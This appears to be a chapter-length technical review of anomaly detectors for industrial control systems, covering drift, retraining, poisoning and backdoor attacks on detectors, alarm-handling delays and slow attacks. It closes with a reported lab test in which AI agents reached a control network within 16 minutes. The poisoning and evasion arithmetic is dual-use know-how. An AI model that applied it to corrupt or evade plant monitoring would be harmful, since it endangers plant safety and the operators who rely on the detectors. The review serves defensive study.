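In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, Islam and Carden (2026) tested this on an extended simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, which makes two liquids, G and H. They chose three operating modes, with G-to-H mass ratios of 50/50, 90/10 and 10/90, and recorded 52 variables every three minutes. They trained four autoencoders with the same structure on normal data, one global model on all three modes and three product-aware models on one mode each.

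The global model had one alarm threshold, and each product-aware model had its own. Islam and Carden set every threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors in normal data. This is loose, since a 5% false-positive rate on samples three minutes apart would give about 24 false alarms a day.

On 28 types of ordinary process fault, the product-aware models did moderately better than the global model, with an F1 score of 0.53 against 0.46 and an AUC of 0.72 against 0.68. AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty sample higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Neither result is good, and the gap is much smaller than in the worked example.

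The difference was far larger in the attack scenarios. As a stand-in for an attack, Islam and Carden switched the plant from one mode to another without informing the detector. They did not simulate forged readings or malicious commands. The product-aware models detected every switch, with reconstruction errors above 10,000, while the global model missed 77.8% (seven of nine runs). The paper reports this percentage as the general result in its summary but as the worst case in its detailed results, where the example is a switch from the 50/50 mode to the 10/90 mode.

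The global model was bound to struggle because its training data included normal readings from the mode to which the plant switched, and it had no information about the intended product. Two narrow ranges would also have missed the switch without a product label. The stress test shows the value of knowing the intended product, but it is weak evidence that the global model's boundary was too wide. The results on ordinary faults are better evidence of that, and they show a modest effect. A fairer comparison would have given the global model the product label as an extra input. Islam and Carden do not claim that separate models are the best possible remedy.

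### If the detector has the wrong product

The same experiment also shows what happens if the plant switches products on schedule but nobody updates the detector. The detector compares correct production with the wrong model, as in the stress test, so the 100% detection rate becomes a 100% false-alarm rate. Operators would probably recognise the cause quickly, since the errors are enormous and begin at the changeover. But if updates are often late, operators may learn to dismiss alarms at changeovers, and could then miss an attack that looks like a late update.

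A wrong label can also hide an attack. If an attacker changes the process and the product label to match, the detector will compare the new readings with a model that fits them and raise no alarm. The label therefore needs at least as much protection as the sensors.

Islam and Carden's system depends on explicit labels, and they propose adding a network to identify the current mode from the sensor data. This would prevent false alarms when a label is updated late, but it would also remove the advantage in the stress test. After an unauthorised switch to product B, the network would identify B from its readings and select B's model, so the system would behave like the detector with two narrow ranges and no product label. To catch the switch, engineers would have to compare the identified mode with an independent source, such as the production schedule.

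A separate model for each product needs enough normal data from that product, so a new product has no model at first. During a changeover, the readings may fit neither the old product nor the new one. Unless the plant also has a model of the changeover itself, operators have to accept either false alarms or a period without monitoring.

### Resetting the threshold or retraining the model

Separate models help with changes that engineers know about. For unexpected drift, as in SWaT between 2015 and 2017, the easiest response is to keep the model and reset the alarm threshold.

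Koistinen and colleagues designed their threshold with this in mind. Their network produces an anomaly score s every ten seconds, and the detector uses only the increase since the previous score:

c(k) = max(0, s(k) − s(k−1))

The threshold is set so that only 0.1% of the values of c collected during a period of normal operation exceed it, which corresponds to about one false alarm every three hours. On the 2015 data, the detector raised alarms for 20 of 41 attacks at this threshold, compared with 15 at the threshold that gave the best F1 score.

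The false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% only if later normal data follow the same distribution as the calibration data. If alarms become more frequent, either something is wrong in the plant or the baseline has drifted. Koistinen and colleagues therefore recommend continuously tracking the false-positive rate to check the model. Somebody has to investigate the alarms first to determine which ones are false.

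They then tried recalibrating the 2015 model's threshold with normal data from 2017 and, separately, training a new model on the 2017 data. Both repairs kept false-positive rates low on recordings from 2019 and would have looked successful by that measure alone, but neither detected the attacks in those recordings effectively.

Koistinen and colleagues take the failure of recalibration as indirect evidence that relations within the testbed had changed, perhaps because somebody altered its configuration. A new threshold cannot correct a model that predicts the wrong relation. However, the two recordings from 2019 last only four hours each and contain five or six attacks on the physical process. The retrained model also missed attacks without raising extra false alarms, so these attacks may have been harder for this kind of network to detect.

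A second version of the detector used network traffic and message contents. After recalibration or retraining, it caught two of six attacks, though even the original had caught only about half of those in 2015. Its false-positive rate stayed on target while its prediction errors grew. This can happen because the threshold applies to jumps in the score, and a slow rise produces few large jumps. Monitoring the average error as well as the number of alarms would therefore help engineers notice gradual drift.

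### Drift tests and automatic retraining

Raeiszadeh and colleagues automate drift detection, the collection of new data and retraining. Their detector uses an LSTM to predict several records ahead and gives each new record a probability of being anomalous. A separate drift test compares the share of anomalous records in the latest window with the share in the previous window. The windows held 150 to 325 records, depending on the dataset.

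If the share rises past a first threshold, the program starts storing new records. If it passes a second threshold, the program declares drift and retrains the LSTM on the stored records. If the share falls back instead, the program treats the rise as a false alarm and deletes the stored records.

The published thresholds are hard to interpret because the text describes them as limits on the difference between the two shares, but the algorithm multiplies the earlier share by them. With the published value of about 0.09, the algorithm would start storing data even if the share of anomalies had fallen by 90%.

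The new version improved on the AUC of an earlier version that did not adapt, from 0.82 to 0.90 on the KDDCup99 dataset, from 0.79 to 0.81 on IoTID20 and from 0.80 to 0.83 on WUSTL-IIoT. Only WUSTL-IIoT comes from industrial control equipment. KDDCup99, which showed the largest gain, contains attacks on an ordinary computer network in the 1990s. The new version also added principal component analysis, so retraining may not account for the whole improvement.

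A more basic weakness of the drift test is that a long attack also raises the share of anomalous records, so the program would store records of the attack and train the LSTM to predict them. This could happen by accident, but an attacker who knows about the retraining could also cause it deliberately.

A safer arrangement uses the same test to trigger a review. An engineer can look for a matching cause in the maintenance log or production schedule, such as a sensor recalibration an hour before the alarms began, and approve retraining only if that cause fits the affected sensors. Operators keep getting false alarms until the review is finished. Review also works better for sudden changes than for wear, which leaves no entry in a log.

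### Comparing different types of sensor

A baseline that depended less on operating conditions would need retraining less often. A heavier load on a motor changes its vibration and its electric current together, so the relation between them may be steadier than either one. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector on this idea. Its network learns to reconstruct each type of sensor data from the other types. In operation, it reconstructs one type from the rest and uses the error as the anomaly score. An ordinary autoencoder can copy part of an anomaly from its input to its output, but this network has to infer the signal from other types of sensor data.

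One test used a 5.5 kW electric motor with a single broken bar in its rotor, a subtle fault. In the hardest version, Jensen and colleagues trained on a healthy motor at 0% and 25% load and tested at up to full load. They compared their method with the best autoencoder for a single sensor type and with one that received all the types joined together. The AUC values were:

| Load | Reconstruction across sensor types | Best single type | All types joined |
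|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% (not in training) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 75% (not in training) | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 100% (not in training) | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| All loads pooled | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.24 is worse than guessing because the healthy motor usually had a higher anomaly score than the broken one. Reconstruction across sensor types avoided this reversal but was still poor at full load. Part of the difficulty is the fault itself, since the AUC at full load was only 0.73 even when the training data covered every load. When the missing loads were between or next to familiar ones, the pooled results were nearly equal, at 0.88 for the new method and 0.87 and 0.86 for the others, so the new method is mainly useful for large changes.

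The pooled results also show that one threshold may not work at every speed. On a second motor dataset, Jensen and colleagues found an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00 at each speed, but only 0.68 when they combined all speeds. Suppose that healthy motors score 1 and faulty ones score 3 at low speed, and that these scores rise to 4 and 6 at high speed. A threshold of 2 separates them perfectly at low speed but flags every healthy motor at high speed, while a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly at high speed but misses every faulty motor at low speed.

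They therefore gave each operating condition its own adaptive threshold, a set number of standard deviations above the average healthy score. The average is exponentially weighted, like the signed average of residuals described earlier, so a new score moves it only slightly, and only scores below a second limit are included. That limit is no higher than the alarm threshold, which keeps obvious faults out of the baseline. It excludes large, sudden anomalies, but a series of small ones below the limit can still shift the baseline.

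With adaptive thresholds, the F1 score for detecting a broken rotor bar was between 0.94 and 0.97. These scores make the detector look better than it is, because most of the test samples came from faulty motors. Together with the published accuracy, they imply a false alarm rate of roughly 6% to 17% on healthy samples, each a tenth of a second long. Jensen and colleagues also chose the threshold settings that gave the best F1 score, which requires labelled examples of faults.

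Like the product-aware autoencoders, this method must be given the current operating condition. It also assumes that a machine healthy just before a load change is still healthy just after it. This is reasonable for wear, but an attacker could choose that moment to act. The tests covered only mechanical faults, not forged readings.

### Lighting in camera inspection

Factories that use cameras to find defective products face a similar problem when the lighting changes. If a detector has learned what undamaged sheet metal looks like under one lamp, a new lamp can shift that baseline even though the metal is the same. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark that includes such changes. According to MVTec, the machine-vision company that publishes it, the dataset has more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios, including rice, fabric and drinks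 cans. The training images show no defects, and some test images use lighting absent from training. *SuperAD* (2025) notes that one established method's score for locating defects fell by 51.1% under mixed lighting.

Newer methods lose much less. VAND's *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (2026) used the dataset to compare detectors under changing light. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that needs no training. The entry uses a large pretrained vision network to describe small areas of defect-free images, stores these descriptions, and measures how far the description of each area in a new image is from the nearest stored one. To prepare for different lighting, it multiplies the brightness of the defect-free images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. This deliberately widens the baseline, so a defect that resembles a change in brightness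 might become harder to find.

The best method's average pixel-level F1 score was 57.4% under the training lighting and 54.4% under mixed lighting. The best entry from 2025 had scored 53.8% and 51.4%, and an older method called EfficientAD 15.4% and 8.0%. The best method now loses only about three points on average when the lighting varies, and its scores differ much more between objects. For fabric, the score fell from 88.5% to 86.1%, and for rice it rose slightly. For cans, which have very fine scratches, it fell from 11.6% to 0.4%.

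The effect of lighting also depends on whether the factory wants to detect defective products or locate their defects. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested a detector that reconstructs each image from prototypes of normal appearance derived from that image, using either one prototype or six. Under one changed lighting condition, the six-prototype version lost 1.7 points in AUC for separating defective from normal images, while the one-prototype version lost 5.1. For locating the defect within the image, the six-prototype version lost more, 9.3 points compared with 4.3.

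## Detectors that keep learning, and attackers who shape what they learn

Retraining a detector to follow drift also lets an attacker influence its baseline. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a detector learns what is normal.

### The retraining loop

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, describe a typical retraining loop. The detector scores new data, keeps whatever raises no alarm, and periodically retrains on it together with the latest part of the old training data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse a detector that updates far more often, adjusting its baseline after every observation. Nobody checks the data in either case, so only the alarm threshold determines what the detector learns.

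Gradual poisoning exploits this loop. The attacker sends readings that are false and slightly unusual but raise no alarm, waits for the detector to learn them, and then sends slightly more unusual ones. Contamination of the first training set doesn't require the loop, because engineers build the detector from recordings that already contain the attack data. A backdoor is a pattern the attacker plants in the training data so that the detector will later accept almost anything containing it.

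### A moving average under attack

The simplest detector that keeps learning shows why gradual poisoning is hard to prevent. Its baseline b is a moving average of the accepted readings x:

b(k+1) = b(k) + λ (x(k) − b(k))

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far each reading x moves the baseline b. The detector raises an alarm when x is more than θ away from b.

Suppose that honest drift changes the reading by g at every step. The gap d between the reading and the baseline then follows

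d(k+1) = (1 − λ) d(k) + g

The gap stops growing when each update removes as much as the drift adds, which happens at d = g/λ. The detector avoids false alarms only if this gap is smaller than θ, so λ must be larger than g/θ.

Now an attacker takes over the sensor and always reports b + θ, the most extreme value that raises no alarm. Each update moves the baseline by λθ, which is larger than g because λ is larger than g/θ. A detector that learns fast enough to follow natural drift therefore lets an attacker move the baseline faster than that drift would.

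Take a pump that delivers 2 litres a second and loses 2 ml/s every day through wear. The detector updates its baseline once a day and raises an alarm if the flow is more than 60 ml/s from it, so λ has to exceed 2/60, or about 0.033. The attacker wants to report a flow of only 1.4 l/s without an alarm, perhaps to make a controller deliver too much water. The baseline must first fall by 540 ml/s, and the alarm distance covers the remaining 60:

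| Learning rate λ | Lag behind wear | Attacker's fastest shift | Time to hide the false flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Would reach 200 ml/s, so false alarms start after 36 days | 0.6 ml/s a day | 900 days |
| 0.05 | 40 ml/s | 3 ml/s a day | 180 days |
| 0.5 | 4 ml/s | 30 ml/s a day | 18 days |

The slowest setting fails badly in normal operation. Once the wear causes an alarm, the detector stops accepting readings, so the baseline stops moving and the false alarms continue until somebody intervenes.

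The attacker's speed advantage over genuine drift is λθ/g, which is the alarm distance divided by the lag. At λ = 0.05 it is 60/40, or 1.5. A designer could reduce it towards 1 by leaving almost no room between the lag and the alarm distance, but ordinary sensor noise would then cause false alarms. A better learning rule can't push it below 1, because the attacker can forge a drift of 2 ml/s a day that looks exactly like wear.

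This result holds only if the attacker controls every accepted reading from the sensor for long enough and the detector judges each reading only by its distance from the current baseline. The attacker must also know the baseline and θ to reach full speed, but copying ordinary wear requires less knowledge.

A fixed reference removes the last condition by keeping the baseline within a set distance of its original value, however slowly the attacker tries to shift it. An independent sensor also removes it, since a second flow meter that the attacker does not control would show that the pump was still delivering 2 litres a second.

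Delayed acceptance is less effective by itself. If the detector waits seven days before learning from a reading, its lag behind the wear grows from 40 to 54 ml/s, and the attacker's fastest shift falls from 3 to about 2.2 ml/s a day, which is still faster than the wear. The delay helps mainly because someone may discover the intrusion and delete the stored readings before the detector learns from them.

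### An attacker with only part of the data

Kloft and Laskov proved the same result for data with any number of dimensions. Their detector accepts new points within a radius r of a centre c, the average of its training points. With a fixed memory of n points, it is the moving average above with λ = 1/n and θ = r. An attacker who supplies all the new data moves the centre by r/n per point, so a shift of five radii takes 5n points.

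A detector that never forgets is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. The attacker then needs at least

n (e^D − 1)

points to shift the centre by D radii. With 1,000 initial points, a shift of five radii takes about 147,000 false points instead of 5,000. But honest data also count for less and less, so this detector eventually can't follow drift.

A stronger protection comes from honest data that the attacker cannot replace. Suppose that the attacker supplies a share ν of the points. These push the centre outwards by up to one radius each, while the honest points pull it back in proportion to the distance D it has already moved. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)Dr, so the expected shift never exceeds

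D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to one radius if the attacker controls half of the data, and to nine radii at 90%.

This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting the honest points, but it might reject them once the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on the false-positive rate. If the rate exceeds the limit, the detector reloads a safe baseline and temporarily stops learning. With a limit of 1% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the maximum expected shift is still only 0.06 radii.

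The bounds suit a web server, where many legitimate users send requests alongside the attacker. But a compromised flow sensor's readings may all be false, in which case ν is 1 and the formula gives no limit. The proof also assumes that legitimate data stay centred on the original baseline, so it does not cover a plant that drifts during the attack.

Kloft and Laskov tested the unprotected detector on real web traffic, using one example from each of 20 classes of attack. The detector stored 250 requests, and each new request replaced the stored one most similar to it. They had thought this rule might be harder to exploit, but the attacker never needed to replace more than 35% of the stored requests to make an attack look normal.

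### Are neural detectors harder to poison?

An autoencoder has no single centre that an attacker can drag in one direction, and retraining it on a false relation between signals may also spoil its reconstruction of normal data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether these properties make it harder to poison. The attacker could forge one sensor and knew the network's weights, the alarm threshold and the retraining schedule. The controller received the same false readings as the detector.

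They tried to hide ten of the attacks in the SWaT recording. One algorithm moved the readings step by step from normal values towards those of the planned attack, and another used the network's gradients to calculate which false readings would have the most effect. They found suitable poison for only four attacks, and only after making those attacks smaller. One of the four had been below the alarm threshold from the start, so it needed no poison.

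These few successes were also easy to prevent. In three of the attacks, the detector monitored only two signals, and adding two related signals stopped the poisoning. Halving the threshold stopped the fourth attack. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical data have too much internal structure for an attacker to change one relation unnoticed, and that their small network had few spare parameters for learning a false one.

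The 2022 evaluation by Kravchik and colleagues was much less reassuring. They selected seven SWaT attacks that forge a tank level, and the step-by-step algorithm hid all seven from a detector that examined two time steps at once. The algorithm still hid six when the detector examined 10 to 30. The hardest case took 39 false sequences, and many took fewer than ten. Poisoning also worked on data from BATADAL and WADI in most settings.

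Both studies tested two of these attacks with the same four monitored signals. In 2020 the extra signals blocked the poisoning even for a much reduced attack, but in 2022 the poisoning succeeded. This may be because the 2020 study used the recorded attacks, some of which forged values far outside the normal range, while the 2022 study imposed similar changes on normal recordings and scaled the data differently. The conflicting results mean at least that a few extra signals are not a dependable defence.

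Kravchik and colleagues then poisoned a detector on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, where the controllers responded to the false readings. They designed four attacks that would force a safety shutdown, and hid all of them with four to eleven false sequences. After poisoning, three of the attacks raised no alarms. The fourth still raised 71 of its original 349 alarms, but only just before the shutdown, after the forgery had ended.

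The simulation also showed what a real attacker would have to overcome. False readings made the controllers open and close valves, which changed other signals and could set off the detector, so the attacker needed a neural network to predict these reactions. Poisoning could also shut the plant down too early, so the attacker needed a second model to choose safe moments and had to let the process recover after each false sequence. Training this second model took between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases, depending on the attack. An attacker without an accurate simulator could hardly collect such data unnoticed.

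Time also limited the attacker. On artificial signals, the attack often needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. If the detector retrained once a week and each false sequence needed its own round of retraining, even eleven sequences would take eleven weeks, and the plant might drift in a different direction in the meantime.

The attacker's knowledge of the detector's neural network also mattered. In all 70 settings that Kravchik and colleagues tried, poisoned data designed for an autoencoder reduced the residual of a convolutional network but failed to hide the attack from it.

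However, poisoning can also hide attacks other than the one it was designed for. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023), models poisoned to hide one of the seven SWaT attacks also missed a different one in 26 of 42 combinations. Twelve of the 26 involved the two attacks that changed a water level slowly, which had been easy to hide in the first place. Walita and colleagues also tried to repeat the poisoning on BATADAL data but could not match the published results.

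### Attacks in the first training set

An attacker does not need access to the retraining loop if the original training data already contain attacks. This can happen without deliberate poisoning, for example when engineers mislabel an attack period or merge the wrong files from the plant's data archive.

The August 2026 study *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measured the effect on eleven detectors. It added attack samples from SWaT to the normal training data, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of that data. The samples were either random or chosen for their closeness to the normal average. A third method added small random errors to normal samples and had little effect. The table gives each detector's F1 score with clean training data and its largest fall under any of these conditions:

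| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| LOF | Density of nearby training points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 samples | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one sample | 0.867 | 0.302 |
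| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of training points | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| MCD | Distance from an average that ignores outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error after reduction to a few combinations of readings | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each reading on its own | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate the sample | 0.733 | 0.000 |

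The best detectors on clean data were among the worst on contaminated data. Random attack samples equal to 1% of the normal data reduced KNN's score from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. KNN compares a new sample with its nearest neighbours, so five similar attack samples in the training data are enough to make the next one look normal. PCA depends on patterns across the whole dataset, which a few samples barely change.

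For most of the detectors, the experiment probably overstates how much an old attack in the training data harms detection of a new one. It split SWaT's one-second samples at random, so the training data could contain an attack sample recorded one second before a test sample. The results show that a detector can learn to accept an attack that was in its training data, but not that it will then miss different attacks.

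The experiment favoured the detectors by resetting every alarm threshold on clean, labelled data that included attacks, which a plant with contaminated records would not have. Its random samples also do not represent a skilled attacker. The study cites earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular, so PCA's small loss here does not guarantee that it would withstand such an attack.

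### Backdoors

Gradual poisoning requires the attacker to predict what the sensors will report during the planned attack. The backdoors designed by Walita and colleagues, which use the on/off states of twelve pumps and valves in the BATADAL water network, avoid this requirement. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of these states, 4,008 never occurred in the normal training data. The attacker picks one of these unused combinations and inserts it into 2% to 20% of the training samples, leaving the sensor readings unchanged. The detector, an autoencoder, learns to associate the combination with normal operation. During a later attack, the attacker reports the same combination to the detector to suppress the alarm.

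The most effective version reduced the share of attacked samples detected, averaged over 14 attacks, from 58% to 19%. It hid two attacks completely, but for another two the share stayed above 80%. When the attacker could alter only the devices on one controller, the average fell to 52%.

Walita and colleagues also report a drop of 0.477 in detection rate compared with unconcealed anomalies. This figure appears to come from a separate set of 1,000 attacked samples, where the rate fell from 99.9% to an average of 52.2% over ten training runs.

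Both comparisons lack a test of the clean detector on the forged combination of pump and valve states. It received the original states, while the backdoored detector received the forged ones. For the most effective version, the attackers had chosen the combination with the help of an existing method for evading detectors at run time. Part of the drop may therefore come from the forgery rather than the corrupted training.

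The backdoor would be hard to notice in ordinary use. On the original test data, which lacked the forged combination, accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%, and the share of alarms that were genuine hardly changed. The detection rate for ordinary attacks fell from 59.7% to 46.5%, but engineers would need labelled attacks and a clean detector for comparison to discover this.

### Safeguards and their costs

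**Cleaning the data.** Few studies consider attacks during training, according to *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (2025). The usual remedy is to remove suspicious samples before training or to use a training method that gives extreme values little weight. Either could help against crude contamination, but gradual poisoning is harder to counter because the attacker chooses every false reading to look acceptable.

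Cleaning the training data can also remove examples of rare but legitimate operations, such as start-ups or filter washes, and the detector will then raise false alarms whenever they happen again. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024) report in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection* that some robust training methods overcompensate in this way and raise more false alarms when the training data contained no attack.

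Walita and colleagues see promise in detecting backdoors by grouping training samples according to the activity they cause inside the neural network, since samples with the planted pattern may form a separate group. They expect another common defense, removing rarely used parts of the network, to make an autoencoder worse at reconstructing normal data. A simpler check would compare pump and valve combinations with those in a trusted older recording, but engineers would have to investigate every new combination, including legitimate ones.

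A smaller λ slows the baseline's updates and gives defenders more time, but in the pump example any value below 0.033 eventually causes false alarms. Halving the alarm distance θ to 30 ml/s doesn't avoid this trade-off, because λ then has to rise above 0.067 to follow the wear, and the attacker can still move the baseline by more than 2 ml/s a day.

A stricter threshold helps when the old one was looser than necessary. Kravchik and colleagues used a default of 0.2 but found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the SWaT data. Many of their poisoning attempts failed at 0.1. Examining longer stretches of data also made poisoning harder and lowered the F1 score for detecting attacks only slightly, from 0.846 with single samples to 0.824 with stretches of 40 samples.

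They also ran two detectors in parallel on artificial signals, one for short stretches and one for long ones. The attacker needed 62 false sequences to hide the larger of two attacks, compared with eight and five when the detectors ran separately. Adding the second detector slowed the attack but did not stop it, and any false alarms it raises add to the operators' workload.

Engineers can freeze the original model as a reference and limit how far later models may depart from it. In the pump example, limiting the baseline's total movement to 200 ml/s would prevent the attacker from reporting less than 1.74 l/s without triggering an alarm. But normal wear would move the baseline that far in 100 days. Someone would then have to inspect the pump and approve a new reference, or accept continuous false alarms.

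The reference must also be clean, since a frozen copy of a contaminated or backdoored model keeps the contamination or backdoor. Kloft and Laskov propose reloading a safe baseline after too many false alarms, but that baseline may be out of date by the time the detector needs it.

**Human approval.** Having an engineer review drift, as suggested earlier, takes time. If a plant had 50 detectors and an engineer spent ten minutes a week reviewing each one, the reviews would take more than eight hours a week. Kravchik and colleagues remark that an operator is more likely to notice a prolonged attack, but they did not test this.

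The engineer may not be able to decide from a plot of the data alone. Over a week, wear lowers the pump's flow by 14 ml/s, while the attacker at λ = 0.05 lowers the reported flow by 21 ml/s. Both look like a slowly ageing pump, and the engineer might approve the false change 26 weeks in a row. The review is more useful if the engineer compares the current baseline with the one from the last physical inspection and measures the flow independently, for example by timing how long the pump takes to fill a tank of known size. This takes more work, so it is practical only for occasional large changes or for the most critical sensors.

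## Attack speed, alarm handling and automated attackers

An engineer who reviews a baseline once a week can keep up with a pump's gradual wear, but an operator may have only minutes to respond to an alarm about an attack in progress. The human-paced adversary assumption is that those minutes will be enough. A monitoring system can rely on this assumption in several places, most of which have little to do with the detector's model of the plant.

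### Delays between an attack and the response

Sampling causes the first delay. Islam and Carden used a simulated chemical plant that supplies readings every three minutes, so an attack there can run for almost three minutes before the detector receives any data about it.

Detectors that accumulate evidence need further time. If an attack raises the average score to z, a CUSUM detector with bias b and threshold τ raises an alarm after about

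steps to alarm = τ / (z − b)

With b = 1.2, τ = 10 and a sample every 30 seconds, an average score of 2.2 triggers an alarm after five minutes, and an average score of 1.4 does so after 25 minutes. Designers choose these settings to keep noise from causing alarms, but each setting also affects how long an attack must last for the detector to catch it in time.

Control rooms with many detectors often use alarm correlation software, which groups related alarms so that one event does not appear on the screen repeatedly. A rule might alert the operator only when two detectors raise an alarm within ten minutes of each other. This removes many false alarms, but it can delay a genuine one by up to ten minutes, and it drops the alarm if the second comes later than that.

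The alarm then joins a queue. Fifty detectors with the settings described at the beginning produce 144 false alarms a day, or six an hour. Suppose that one operator needs six minutes on average to check an alarm and could therefore handle ten an hour. If alarms arrive at random and the checking time varies in a standard way (an exponential distribution), the average wait in hours before the operator opens an alarm is

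average wait = (a / s) / (s − a)

where a is the number of alarms an hour and s the number the operator can handle. Here the wait is nine minutes. With 75 detectors, a rises to nine and the wait to 54 minutes, so half as many false alarms again make a genuine alarm wait six times as long. An attacker who can set off detectors elsewhere in the plant could exploit this to delay the response without hiding anything.

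After checking the alarm, the operator may need permission to act. SIGA, a vendor of industrial security products, lists the options in *A Process Oriented Upgrade to Obsolete Incident Response Playbooks* (2026) as continuing to run, isolating equipment, running at reduced capacity and shutting down in an emergency. It points out that this choice gets harder the longer it takes to establish whether the attack has affected the physical process.

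Some detection rules depend more directly on human habits. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) advises plants to look for activity outside working hours and for connection patterns that suggest a script. These rules should catch careless automation, but attackers can set a script to run during working hours and pause for random intervals. Script-like patterns are also common in normal operation, because control-room computers poll the PLCs at regular intervals all day. Rules that look for repeated failed attempts have a similar weakness, because attackers can make their mistakes beforehand on their own PLC.

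### A correct alarm that comes too late

These delays add up in the water tank example from the first section. The tank has a base of 2 square metres and a rim at 1.1 m, the pump delivers 2 litres a second, and the outlet is shut. An attacker freezes the reported level at 0.5 m, so the controller keeps the pump running. The detector scores one-minute windows and raises an alarm after two abnormal ones in a row. The queueing and checking times are those calculated above, and the other delays are plausible guesses.

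| Minute | Event | Real level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker freezes the reported level | 0.50 m |
| 2 | The detector raises an alarm | 0.62 m |
| 3 | The correlation software passes the alarm to the operator's queue | 0.68 m |
| 10 | The tank overflows | 1.10 m |
| 12 | The operator opens the alarm | 1.10 m |
| 18 | The operator confirms the attack and asks to stop the pump | 1.10 m |
| 28 | A supervisor agrees, and the pump stops | 1.10 m |

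This detector did very well by the usual measures, flagging 26 of the 28 attacked windows, a detection rate of 93%, but about 2,160 litres of water still spilled. A perfect detector with no delay would have stopped the pump only two minutes earlier.

People can prevent the damage only if detection and handling together take less time than the process needs to reach a dangerous state. In the simulated reactor that took 20 hours to reach an unsafe pressure, detection could take two hours and the operators' response another half hour, which would still leave 17.5 hours to spare. The assumption that people can respond in time is therefore reasonable for some processes and hopeless for others, even with the same detector and staff.

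A late alarm still has some value because engineers can use it to identify which readings not to trust when they repair the plant. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers from the US standards institute, starts from the premise that defences cannot eliminate every risk, so plants also need a plan for restoring operations.

Automation mainly shortens the work that comes before the physical attack, such as finding the control network, learning what the equipment does and preparing false readings. It does not speed up the physical process, so a tank, for example, fills no faster. Network-traffic detectors have to catch the attacker during this preparation, because residual detectors and learned models of sensor data usually have nothing to detect until it is over.

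### Attackers who outlast the detector's memory

An attacker can also evade the detector by moving slowly. CUSUM subtracts b at every step, so deviations smaller than b do not accumulate. The signed average with β = 0.1 halves a residual's weight in about seven steps, or three and a half minutes at one sample every 30 seconds. The correlation rule with a ten-minute window cannot link two attack steps that are a day apart.

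Rules for network activity have the same problem. Suppose a server raises an alarm after more than ten failed logins in an hour. An attacker who tries nine passwords an hour can try 6,480 in 30 days without raising an alarm.

Counting failed logins over a longer period helps a great deal in this case. If staff mistype about five passwords a day, they produce 150 failed logins in 30 days, with a standard deviation of about 12. A limit of 187 is three standard deviations above that average and would let an attacker make about 37 attempts a month without exceeding it. The hourly rule would still be useful because it stops a fast attacker after about ten attempts. The monthly rule would also require the plant to keep a month of records, and it depends more heavily on a stable baseline because staff would have to keep mistyping passwords at the same rate.

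Some intrusions last longer than any of these windows. Stuxnet probably went undiscovered for more than a year. If a plant infected at the start of that period deleted its network logs after 90 days, it would have lost the record of the infection at least nine months before anyone knew to look for it. Engineers could still find the worm on the plant's machines, but they might not be able to tell how it arrived or which recordings of "normal" operation were made before the infection.

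Slow attacks have traditionally taken sustained human effort, since somebody has to maintain access and remember what to do next. A program can wait for months with almost no human effort and then act within minutes. An automated attacker could therefore move too slowly for one detection rule to catch and too fast for another during the same intrusion.

### How quickly AI agents get through a network

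In October 2026, the consulting company Booz Allen published tests in which AI models attacked industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and reached an industrial control network just over 16 minutes after the perimeter was compromised. They navigated unfamiliar systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) reports that the models also moved equipment within the 16 minutes, but it is safer to rely on Townsend's narrower account, which gives that time only for reaching the control network.

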